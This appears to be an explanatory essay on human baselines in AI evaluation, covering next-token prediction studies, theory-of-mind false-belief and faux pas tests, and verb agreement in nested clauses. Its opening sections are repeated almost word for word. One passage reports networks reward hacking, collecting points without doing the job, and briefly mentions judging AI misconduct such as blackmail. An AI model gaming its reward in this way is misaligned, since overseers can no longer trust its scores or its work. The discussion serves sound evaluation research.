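# Human baselines and the judgment of AI behavior

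## What a human baseline is, and which claims about AI need one

A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on a task under stated conditions, used for comparison with an AI system. Anyone who calls a system humanlike, superhuman or worse than any person would be is comparing it with people. Often only the AI has been tested, and the human score is an assumed baseline, which the writer takes for granted or estimates without testing anyone. Testing people is slow and costs money, and most of us feel we already know what people can do, though that feeling was badly wrong for next-word prediction.

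### Guessing the next word

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly by having them predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces this task to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who published experiments in 1951 on predicting the next letter of an English text.

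Text prediction is usually scored by perplexity, and lower is better. A predictor that always gave equal probability to twelve tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 12. In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, Steve Omohundro put people at about 12 and GPT-3 at 20.5. OpenAI had published a human figure of 1 to 2 for LAMBADA, a narrower test of guessing single words from a long context, on which GPT-3 scored 3. Either comparison would suggest to a reader that people predicted text better than GPT-3.

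Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, looked up where these numbers came from, since OpenAI had cited no source. The figure of 12 went back to a 2017 study in which people rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) rather than predicting words. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some weak language models, then extended it far past the data to a "human" point.

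Shlegeris and colleagues tested how well people predict the next token in random stretches of web text. The sixty players, who were staff and advisers of their lab or members of a Facebook group, earned $30 an hour. Each player guessed a token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1/1,400 the size of GPT-3, beat every player. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't help much.

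One weakness is that the players had never studied how the software cuts text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably on the 62% of tokens that were whole words. It isn't clear how much of that change comes from tokenization and how much from the filter favouring words that people find easy.

Accuracy also ignores most of what a model produces, since the model is trying to get all the probabilities right and a player names only one favourite. No person can write down 50,000 probabilities. In a second experiment 54 people instead saw the start of a text with two candidate tokens, one real and one from the small model GPT-2-small, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. Write *h*(*x*) for a person's probability that token *x* comes next. Each answer gives a ratio *h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*), and because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, the ratios against the true token *y* are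 enough to recover its probability:

*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ*ₓ* [*h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but Shlegeris and colleagues estimated it from a few likely alternatives sampled from GPT-2-small, weighted to correct for how often that model would pick them. People again did worse than the small models. This result probably deserves less weight than the first. The researchers acknowledge that the method treats all players as sharing one set of probabilities and penalizes anyone who is bad at stating confidence in percentages, and that some players found the scoring confusing.

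## What a human baseline is, and which claims about AI need one

A human baseline is the measured result of a described group of people on a task, under stated conditions, used for comparison with an AI system. Anyone who calls a system humanlike, superhuman or worse than any person would be is making that comparison. Often only the AI has been tested, and the writer relies on an assumed baseline, which is a human score taken for granted or estimated without testing anyone. Testing people is slow and costs money, and most people feel they already know what people can do, though that feeling was badly wrong about next-word prediction.

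### Guessing the next word

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, largely by having them predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces this task to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 published experiments on predicting the next letter of an English text.

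The usual score is perplexity, and lower is better. A predictor would score 12 if it always split its probability evenly among twelve tokens, one of them correct. In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, Steve Omohundro put people at about 12 and GPT-3 at 20.5. OpenAI had published a human figure of 1 to 2 for LAMBADA, a narrower test of guessing single words from a long context, on which GPT-3 scored 3. People appeared to be ahead in both comparisons.

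Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of these numbers in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. OpenAI had cited no source. The figure of 12 came from a 2017 study in which people rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) but did not predict any words. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some weak language models, then extended it far past the data to estimate a human value.

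Shlegeris and colleagues paid sixty people $30 an hour to guess the next token in random stretches of web text. The players were staff and advisers of their lab or members of a Facebook group. After each guess, a player saw the right answer and moved on to the next token. The players averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1/1,400 the size of GPT-3, scored higher than every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

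One weakness is that the players had never studied how the software cuts text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably on tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the total. It isn't clear how much of that change comes from tokenization and how much from the filter favouring words that people find easy.

Accuracy also leaves out most of what a model produces, since a player names one favourite and a model spreads its bets over some 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people saw the start of a text with two candidate tokens, one real and one from the small model GPT-2-small, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. Write *h*(*x*) for a person's probability that token *x* comes next. Each answer gives a ratio *h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*), and because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, the ratios against the true token *y* are enough to recover its probability:

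*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σₓ [*h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the researchers estimated it from a few likely alternatives, weighted to correct for how often GPT-2-small would produce them. People again scored worse than small models. This result deserves less weight than the first, for three reasons given in the paper: the method assumes that all players share the same set of probabilities, it lowers the scores of players who are bad at stating their confidence in percentages, and some players found the scoring confusing.

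None of this makes GPT-2 a better writer than a person, because a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the ways a stranger on the internet might have continued. "Superhuman" here means better than sixty paid people with at most a few hours' practice. A Go champion has trained for years and beaten a large field, and nobody has put that much effort into guessing tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues think even the best humans would very probably lose to the larger models, which seems right but is a guess.

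### Level, likeness and propensity

"Better than people at predicting tokens" is a level claim, a claim that an AI system does better or worse than people at a task. To support it, a researcher needs the average human score on the same items and some idea of how much people's scores vary.

A likeness claim is a claim that an AI system succeeds and fails in the same pattern as people, or by the same process. Average scores can't establish this, because two test-takers can both score 70% and miss entirely different questions. Testing the claim requires a record of which items each person and each system failed, and claims about process usually require further experiments.

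Propensity claims concern how readily a system does something, such as lying, when it has the chance. The human baseline for such a claim is the proportion of people who did the same thing when they had the same chance.

Suppose a model fails 30 of 100 reasoning questions, and a critic concludes that it can't really reason. If people answer all 100 correctly, the critic's conclusion has some support, because the model makes mistakes on these questions that people don't make.

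If people also fail 30 questions on average, the critic's argument applies to them too, and the level claim no longer holds. But the average doesn't show whether the model and people fail the same questions. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, the model and a typical person would both fail about 9 questions (0.3 × 0.3 × 100) and would match, both right or both wrong, on about 58. If they shared 25 failures, that would point to a common difficulty or to bad questions. The average can also hide differences between people. If half of them failed nothing and the other half failed 60, nobody who took the test would have a score close to the model's.

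If people fail 60 questions on average, the model beats the average person. A critic who concludes from the model's failures that it can't reason then has to say the same of most people, unless the test is broken. The questions may be ambiguous, the answer key may be wrong, or people may have got bored and clicked through. Even with a better score than the average person, the model could be failing 30 questions that nearly everyone gets right, so its mistakes could still be quite unlike a person's.

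If nobody has tested people, all of these explanations fit. We know only that the model got 70 questions right under those conditions, which is enough to compare it with another model but not with a person. Writers tend to assume that people would make no errors, because the questions look easy to whoever wrote them. The argument over altered false-belief stories, which test whether a model can follow what a character wrongly believes, began with a missing human baseline of this sort.

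### What a failure can show

Even a good baseline only records what the humans and the model did, and the critic was talking about what the model *can* do. Cognitive scientists call what someone does performance and what they can do competence, a distinction from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare humans with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence, which researchers who study infants and animals had long ago learned to deal with. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but in experiments that require no motor control, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the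 difference between species. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never talk, which might be because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

When comparing machines with people, Firestone recommends matching the conditions in whichever direction the case allows. A tester can put human limits on the machine. Image-recognition networks seem to see very differently from people because they misread photographs after pixel changes too small for people to see. When Elsayed and colleagues required the changes to survive a filter that imitates the human retina, altered pictures of cats started to look like dogs to people too, at least in a brief glimpse. A tester can also put machine limits on people. Networks that labelled a patch of visual noise "crossword puzzle" had to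 choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given a similar list picked the network's label more often than chance. Or the tester can give people and machines different versions of the task, much as experimenters reward rats with water and undergraduates with course credit.

Eyesight and answer format don't explain every difference between people and AI. For example, Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial, and all nine stayed at or near chance.

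Researchers mostly apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in one direction. They ask whether a model earned a good score through some shortcut, but they treat a bad score as a missing ability. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) see this asymmetry as a form of anthropocentric bias, the habit of holding models to human standards without justifying those standards. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence. One of their counterexamples is an experimental model that can run more or fewer internal steps before answering. It had to fill in a blank in a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, where somebody needs larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few steps the model favoured "jars", but with more steps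 it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's success because the model reached it by a method humans don't use. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, whether or not people add that way, but a network that looks up memorised sums in a table can't. In the terms used above, a nonhuman method undermines a likeness claim but doesn't affect a level claim.

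### Inflated people and excused machines

Comparisons between humans and other minds can also go wrong by exaggerating what human minds do, an error the philosopher Buckner named "anthropofabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. His example was the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and want. Sceptics required chimpanzees to show an abstract grasp of mental states that holds up across very different situations, while conceding that people rarely use one in everyday life. Drawing on David Hume, Buckner proposes choosing criteria that apply fairly to humans and animals and being equally sceptical about both.

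Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) applies the argument to neural networks. Critics complained that networks need enormous numbers of examples where a child needs one. Buckner replied that ten minutes with a new toy gives an infant tens of thousands of examples, if we count the changing views and the brain's replays during sleep. His figure is an estimate too, but it shows how much the critics assumed when they counted only one example.

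Buckner's answer to a complaint about conduct is weaker. Networks that learn from rewards sometimes "reward hack", which means they find a way to collect the points without doing the job. Buckner points out that people do this too, and describes players of the video game *Fallout 4* building and dismantling statues for twelve hours straight because each one earned a little experience. This shows that people reward hack, but not how often. If 2% of players did it and a network did it in 90% of runs, it would be true that people do it too, but that wouldn't answer the complaint.

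Someone who excuses every machine failure because people also err is guessing at the human baseline, as is a critic who assumes people are flawless, though in the opposite direction. Millière and Rathkopf warn against fighting one bias with the other, and quote the philosopher Elliott Sober: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism."

### The choices behind a baseline

Researchers measuring a human baseline have to decide which people to test and how many, what to tell them, how much practice, time and pay to give them, which tools to allow, and how to score the answers. Any of these choices can change the human score.

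The choice of people probably matters most. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects to any single "human level", since the figure depends on the benchmark and on who took it. It suggests scales that run from questions nearly everyone can answer to questions only a tiny fraction can, with the share of people who can answer falling by a constant factor at each level. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, complains that a weak comparison group makes AI look better. His example is a 2023 study in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, against 22% of the physicians' answers. The physicians were answering strangers on Reddit, which is a poor way to measure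 a doctor's best work.

A human baseline drawn from only a few people is imprecise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval around the average of five people extends about 19 points either way. With fifty people, it extends about 4 points.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for giving people and models the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Identical treatment isn't always fair, though, because people tire and forget and models don't. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) advise running a small pilot first, to check that people understand the task and that the pay is reasonable, and including easy questions to catch participants who aren't paying attention. Excluding those participants raises the human score, so readers need to know about it. The framework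 also advises research teams to leave their own members out of the sample. Shlegeris and colleagues recruited some of their participants from their own lab, although keen colleagues would, if anything, have raised the human score.

Whether a model is "above human level" can depend on whether it is compared with the average person, the best person or a majority vote of fifty people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, therefore asks developers to justify an unusual choice of summary score for human performance. It also asks them to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers with no human baseline are asked to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

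### Claims that need no baseline

Some claims about AI don't need a human baseline, such as that one model outscores another, that a model has improved since last year, or that it did a certain thing at least once. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) goes further and criticises using human performance as the main yardstick, because this rewards systems for replacing people.

Checking a fixed safety requirement doesn't require a human baseline either. A hospital might forbid its dosing software ever to exceed a drug's maximum dose. To check the software, the hospital counts violations, and nurses' error rate doesn't affect whether that count is zero. The error rate may well matter when deciding whether to buy the software or whether zero was a sensible limit. People do dispute whether perfect conduct is the right standard for misconduct such as blackmail. But if the manufacturer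 advertises the software as safer than a nurse, that is a level claim, and checking it requires testing nurses too.

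## Theory of mind: small changes to false-belief stories

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief task, a story about a character who believes something the child knows is false. In one such story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see into it. She reads the label, so she presumably thinks the bag holds chocolate. To answer correctly, a child has to set aside their own knowledge that it holds popcorn. In the other common version, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the child has to predict where the owner will look for it. Children start to pass these tasks at about age four.

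### GPT-4 and the six-year-olds

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of language models. He reported that the first GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them, comparable to children of three and a half, and that a version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds. He suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

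The final version, Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used much stricter scoring. Each false-belief story came with three near-copies in which the character's belief is true, to catch models that simply repeat the label. All four stories also appeared in reverse, so that popcorn labelled "chocolate" became chocolate labelled "popcorn". A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions about the eight stories correctly. A GPT-3 model from November 2022 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski again put at the level of six-year-olds.

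Those six-year-olds came from past studies, which did not use Kosinski's 40 tasks or his rule that all 16 answers must be correct. A child who had a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the other questions, would get all 16 right only 44% of the time, so the comparison may have been unfair to GPT-4. But GPT-4's training data probably included many more false-belief stories than a six-year-old has encountered.

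Kosinski argued from his results that either these tests measure theory of mind and some language models have it, or the models don't have it and psychologists need to rethink tests they have used on children for decades.

### Ullman's eight changes

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories and changed each in four ways. The first story is the one about the bag of popcorn. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. Most of the changes give the character a way to know the truth, and in one the question is about Mark, who moved the cat.

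Ullman gave GPT-3.5 each story followed by an unfinished sentence and recorded the probability of each possible next word. On the original stories, the model had correctly assigned 99% to "chocolate" for what Sam believes and 98% to "basket" for where John thinks the cat is. The changes made those answers wrong, but the model mostly kept giving them.

| Story | Change | Probability of the old answer: what the character believes | Probability of the old answer: what she loves eating, or where he will look |
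|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| Popcorn | A friend she trusts has told her it's popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
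| Cat | The question is about Mark | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 still got the cat story wrong when John looked carefully around the room, and when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box. It succeeded only on the transparent bag story, in which Sam is delighted to find the bag and the model gave "popcorn" as what she loves eating. Ullman had first reported a failure there too, but later found that a stray double space in his prompt had changed the answer.

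The transparent bag and the phone call are clearer tests than the change that makes Sam unable to read. If she can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to think it holds either chocolate or popcorn, so completing the unfinished sentence means giving her a belief she shouldn't have.

Ullman argued that a few failures of this kind should outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 small multiplication problems correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to say that it multiplies with 99% accuracy, because the failure suggests that it memorised the small products and never learned to multiply. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that we can't tell from a few failures how common failure is. That was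 a reasonable complaint at the time, but Shapira and colleagues then made the containers transparent in a larger set of Kosinski's labelled-container stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% right, so Ullman hadn't just been lucky in his choice of stories.

His argument also relied on an assumed human baseline. He wrote that the changes "shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM" (theory of mind), which implies that ordinary adults would handle them easily, but he didn't test any adults.

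### 1,907 people and five tests

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) did test people. The researchers recruited native English speakers aged 18 to 70 online and paid them £12 an hour. They excluded thirteen people, some for apparently using a language model to write their answers, which left 1,907. Of these, 250 took one of five standard tests, 757 read a single false-belief story, most of them altered in the way Ullman's were, and 900 answered questions about a single social blunder or a variant of one.

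The five tests covered false belief, irony, hints (what someone wants when they remark that the room is hot), "strange stories" (why a character says something that isn't literally true) and faux pas (remarks that accidentally give offence). About 50 people took each test. Strachan and colleagues ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, through each test 15 times in separate chats. The people and the models got the same text and wrote free-form answers.

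| Test | GPT-4 against people | GPT-3.5 against people | LLaMA2-70B against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Both near the maximum | Both near the maximum | Both near the maximum |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

We can learn little from the false-belief result because everyone was at ceiling, so close to the top score that the test can't separate good performers. GPT-4's lead was barely statistically significant on irony and hints, and clearer on the strange stories.

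Most of the tests were public, so the models could have memorised them. To check for this, Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for every test except irony, which was unpublished. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones. This is decent evidence against memorisation for hints and strange stories, where models answer in their own words. The evidence is weaker for false belief, as Strachan and colleagues acknowledge, because the new stories have the same structure with different names and objects. A model that has learned the structure would pass without tracking anyone's beliefs.

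On average, GPT-4 scored as well as or better than the people tested on four of the five tests. These averages don't show that GPT-4 handles the tests the way people do. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compares scores item by item and finds no systematic tendency for people and models to fail the same items.

### People read the altered stories

The first draft of *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* contained no altered stories. According to the published peer reviews, a reviewer complained that the new false-belief items all followed the old pattern and asked for harder ones. Strachan and colleagues then applied adapted versions of Ullman's four changes to the cat story and to two others, about a carton of orange juice and some chocolate biscuits, and gave the altered stories to both people and models.

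Each person read one story and answered one question about it. According to the paper's summary, 757 people also failed on half of the changes, but 152 of them read an ordinary false-belief story for comparison, so 605 read an altered one. The supplement divides them as follows.

| Version | People | How people did | How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | 152 | Failed | Failed |
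| "On" instead of "in" | 152 | Failed | Failed |
| The mover tells the owner beforehand | 150 | Did better | Failed |
| The question is about the mover | 151 | Did better | Not listed among their failures |

LLaMA2-70B also did badly overall, though it consistently passed the version about the mover.

In one story, Lucy leaves her juice in a clear plastic box, and Mia moves it to a glass-fronted cabinet while Lucy is out. People too were likely to answer that Lucy would look in the box. By Ullman's standard that is a mistake, because Lucy can see the juice as soon as she comes in, but it's an understandable one. Participants read that Lucy doesn't know what happened while she was out, and then have to say where she will look when she comes home. They could reasonably take the question to mean where she will look first, before scanning the kitchen.

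The supplement points to a pattern that fits this reading. People did badly on the two versions in which the character can learn the truth only after coming back into the room, and better on the two in which the character's belief is settled beforehand. The GPT models also failed the phone-call version, even though it is explicit in the story that John believes Mark. This seems to me the most useful result in the study, because people succeed there and GPT-4 doesn't.

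So Ullman's assumption was wrong for two of the four changes tested on people. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept this finding but note that the models still did significantly worse than people on these stories. They ask whether to emphasize that neither group is perfect or that people are better. The reviewer who had asked for altered stories argued that if a machine that supposedly multiplies fails a batch of new problems, it is a poor defence that people get multiplication wrong too, unless they get it wrong to the same degree and in the same way.

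The reviewer's point is a valid objection to using the human failures to excuse the models. But Ullman originally inferred that the models lack theory of mind because they failed after trivial changes to the stories. Many adults also fail the transparent-container stories, so the same inference would imply that they lack theory of mind too. The remaining evidence against the models is the gap in scores between them and humans, and the phone call story.

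Strachan and colleagues gave people only stories about moved objects, so they provide no human score for the popcorn story, in which a transparent bag has a false label. Later papers have made this less clear. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) cites Strachan and colleagues for the claim that people did poorly on the labelled container too.

Pi and colleagues' own experiment still helps explain why models fail. They used 14 stories about transparent containers with wrong labels, ran each 20 times and added a few words at a time. GPT-4 scored about 20%, while guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" or adding that anyone can see inside made no difference. GPT-4's score rose to about 40% when the story said that the character looks at the container, and to about 90% when it said that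 she looks and recognizes what is inside. Two control sentences helped less. Having her recognize what the label says gave 27%, and having her "visualize" the contents gave 56%.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 wasn't inferring that a character who looks at something recognizes it. They consider that inference arguably part of theory of mind, so the failure still counts against the model, although it was doing more than matching familiar wording. But a sentence saying that the character recognizes the contents nearly gives away the answer, and without results from people on the same 14 stories, we can't tell how much help a human reader would have needed.

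### The faux pas test

GPT-4 scored below people on only one of the five tests, faux pas, which was also the only test where LLaMA2-70B scored above them. Both results turned out to be misleading.

In one of the stories, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. Test-takers then answer whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, and a question that checks whether they followed the story. The last question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Strachan and colleagues scored only this last question, and the correct answer is always no.

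GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recognized that Jill would feel hurt, but they usually answered the last question by saying that the story doesn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

Strictly speaking, the models were right, since the story never says what Lisa knew. One of the paper's peer reviewers raised the same objection to another item, in which Uncle Tom says he dislikes apple pie to someone who has made one. Strachan and colleagues found that only about 78% of people had given the expected answer on that item, and replaced it as the paper's example with the curtains story, on which 92% had. Even so, people almost never answered that they couldn't tell. To be marked correct on this test, one has to commit to the most likely explanation, which most people do without being asked.

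There were three possible explanations for GPT-4's answers: it could not infer what Lisa knew, it produced several possibilities but could not rank them, or it could rank them but would not endorse one. Strachan and colleagues tested these explanations by asking instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, and GPT-3.5 improved greatly, though it still failed to recognize the faux pas on about 9% of items. This favours the third explanation. Strachan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training against making things up caused this caution, which is plausible, but they had no version of GPT-4 without that training to compare.

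A model could still answer the new question correctly every time by attributing ignorance to everyone, because the right answer was always "didn't know". That could explain GPT-4's perfect score and why LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original test.

To check, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Michael, who was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, goes to a reunion and meets Amanda from his English class. In the first ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't coming. In the second, she asks where the bar is, and in the third, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. After each ending, the reader says whether it is more likely that Amanda realized she was talking to her old classmate or that she didn't. A reader who follows the story should lean toward "didn't realize" after the first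 ending and "realized" after the third, with the second somewhere between. Each of the 900 people saw one story with one ending, and each model answered all 18 combinations 15 times.

People's answers shifted in both directions, as did those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. LLaMA2-70B said "didn't know" more often after the insult than after the question about the bar, so the text had some effect on its answers. But its answers didn't clearly differ between the question about the bar and the question about Michael's poetry, where Amanda evidently knows who he is. It also answered that somebody had said something they shouldn't have in every story, including those where the remark was harmless. About 19% of people said this of the neutral endings. LLaMA2's high score on the original test therefore probably owed a lot to a tendency to attribute ignorance, which was always the right answer on that test.

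GPT-4 did much better, though it still didn't answer as people do. After the neutral ending, it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 for people. When the remark implied that the speaker knew, it said it was unsure in 17 of 90 responses, while none of the 298 people were unsure. Its explanations were also often poor. The supplement reports that on the reworded curtains question, the most common kind of explanation from both GPT models was circular, for example that Lisa probably didn't know because she had made the remark without realizing.

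Strachan and colleagues needed both the human scores and the reworded questions to rule out two conclusions. Without the human scores, a critic could have cited GPT-4's faux pas score as evidence that it doesn't understand embarrassment, which confuses performance with competence. If they hadn't followed up with the reworded questions, someone could have announced that LLaMA2 understands social situations better than people do.

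### Matching answers and matching computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Under behavior-matching, a model has theory of mind if it draws the same conclusions about other minds as people do. Under computation-matching, it must also reach those conclusions by the same kind of mental procedure.

They put this in terms of functions. A person sees an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* by some procedure *f*, so that *M* = *f*(*A*). A model given the same action infers *M*′ = *f*′(*A*). Behavior-matching means that *M* = *M*′, and computation-matching means that *f* = *f*′. Researchers who say that models have theory of mind have mostly shown the first, while those who deny it have mostly looked for the second, so both can be right.

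Two systems can give the same answers by different procedures. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and touches the dot on its own head, showing that it recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but that would be no reason to stop using the test on children. Ullman answers Kosinski's dilemma in the same way. The false-belief task can be a good test for four-year-olds, who haven't read thousands of examples, and a bad one for a language model.

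A human baseline can show whether people and models give the same answers, at least for the stories tested and the people who read them. If *f* and *f*′ were the same, people and models would give the same answers to every story, apart from noise and differences in how they took the test. A clear difference in answers is therefore evidence against a shared procedure, but agreement doesn't settle whether the procedure is shared.

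To suggest a nonhuman procedure, though, a model's answer has to differ from the answers people actually give. Ullman's transparent-container stories were meant to produce such a difference, but people gave the same answer as the models, so those stories no longer distinguish the two groups. The phone-call story still does, because the GPT models failed it and people did better. It doesn't show what procedure the models use. Finding that out requires experiments more like Pi and colleagues', ideally with people tested alongside the models.

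Hu and colleagues add that altered stories tend to get longer and more complicated, and that such stories then test other things besides theory of mind, such as knowing what "transparent" implies. But the reviewer of Strachan and colleagues' paper pointed out that the ordinary stories also rely on physical knowledge, since the reader has to know that Sally can't see through a wall. Both points seem right to me, and the practical remedy is to test the extra knowledge separately.

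Putting a scene into words can also mislead. Someone watching Sam with a clear bag of popcorn would hardly notice the label, but a reader told that Sam reads the label may assume the writer mentioned it for a reason. This could affect people as much as models, which is another reason to measure people's answers. Hu and colleagues recommend doing so whenever possible instead of assuming that people would score at ceiling. Ullman, one of the three authors, had made that assumption in 2023.

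### How often researchers test people

Sarıtaş and colleagues reviewed 58 papers on theory of mind in machines, of which 49 ran experiments on language models. Only 17 of the 49 (34.7%) compared the models with people on the same task. Some of the others may not have needed a human comparison, if they only tested whether one way of prompting a model worked better than another. But the reviewers regard the low figure as a possible shortcoming of the field, and it is plainly a shortcoming for claims about "humanlike" social reasoning.

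Existing comparisons give mixed results. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Van Duijn and colleagues gave the same tasks to 11 models, 37 children aged seven to eight and 36 aged nine to ten, which allows a sounder comparison with children than scores borrowed from older studies. Some of the models trained to follow instructions outperformed the children. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) assembled six experiments, on topics from belief to emotion, and collected human scores for each. Street and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 beat people at sixth-order inferences, which involve six nested mental states (she thinks that he hopes that they know, and so on). People find these very hard to keep track of, so GPT-4's advantage may reflect memory more than social insight.

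Chen and colleagues wrote a set of tests from scratch so that no model could have memorised them, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people (described in Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). This is probably a fairer estimate of GPT-4's level than its results on published tests, although the mix of tasks differs from Strachan and colleagues'.

Keller and Eisenmann's review is from July 2026, but the only models it names when discussing theory of mind are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. These models' failures on transparent bags don't show what a current model would do. The review also describes Ullman's stories without mentioning that people failed some of them.

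If a new model passed the old stories, the result would be hard to interpret, because the stories and their answers have been public since 2023. Ullman acknowledged in a footnote that publishing his alterations would probably make life harder for future researchers, and he apologized.

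## Grammar: nested clauses and judgments of correctness

English verbs agree with their subjects, so one man *holds* the keys and two men *hold* them. Agreement gets hard when one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red." A reader has to remember that "keys" is plural for seven words before reaching "are". Those words include a second subject, "man", with its own verb, "holds", and another noun, "cabinet", which is right next to "holds" but isn't its subject. Matching each verb to the nearest noun works in most sentences, but it fails for "holds" if the man is near several cabinets, because the nearest noun is then plural.

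Linguists in Chomsky's tradition call the ability to nest phrases inside phrases recursion, and many regard it as the hallmark of human language. So it mattered when researchers reported that people could handle sentences with nested phrases and language models couldn't. But only the people had received instructions and practice.

### Trained students and untrained models

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) began with small Italian models of an older type, which read one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. Each model had 1,300 internal units. On average, switching off just two of them reduced the accuracy of verb agreement with a distant plural subject to chance. Lakretz and colleagues reasoned that so few units could track only one distant subject at a time, so they predicted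 errors on the inner verb while the units were tracking the outer subject. As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the main model they studied chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than the right one.

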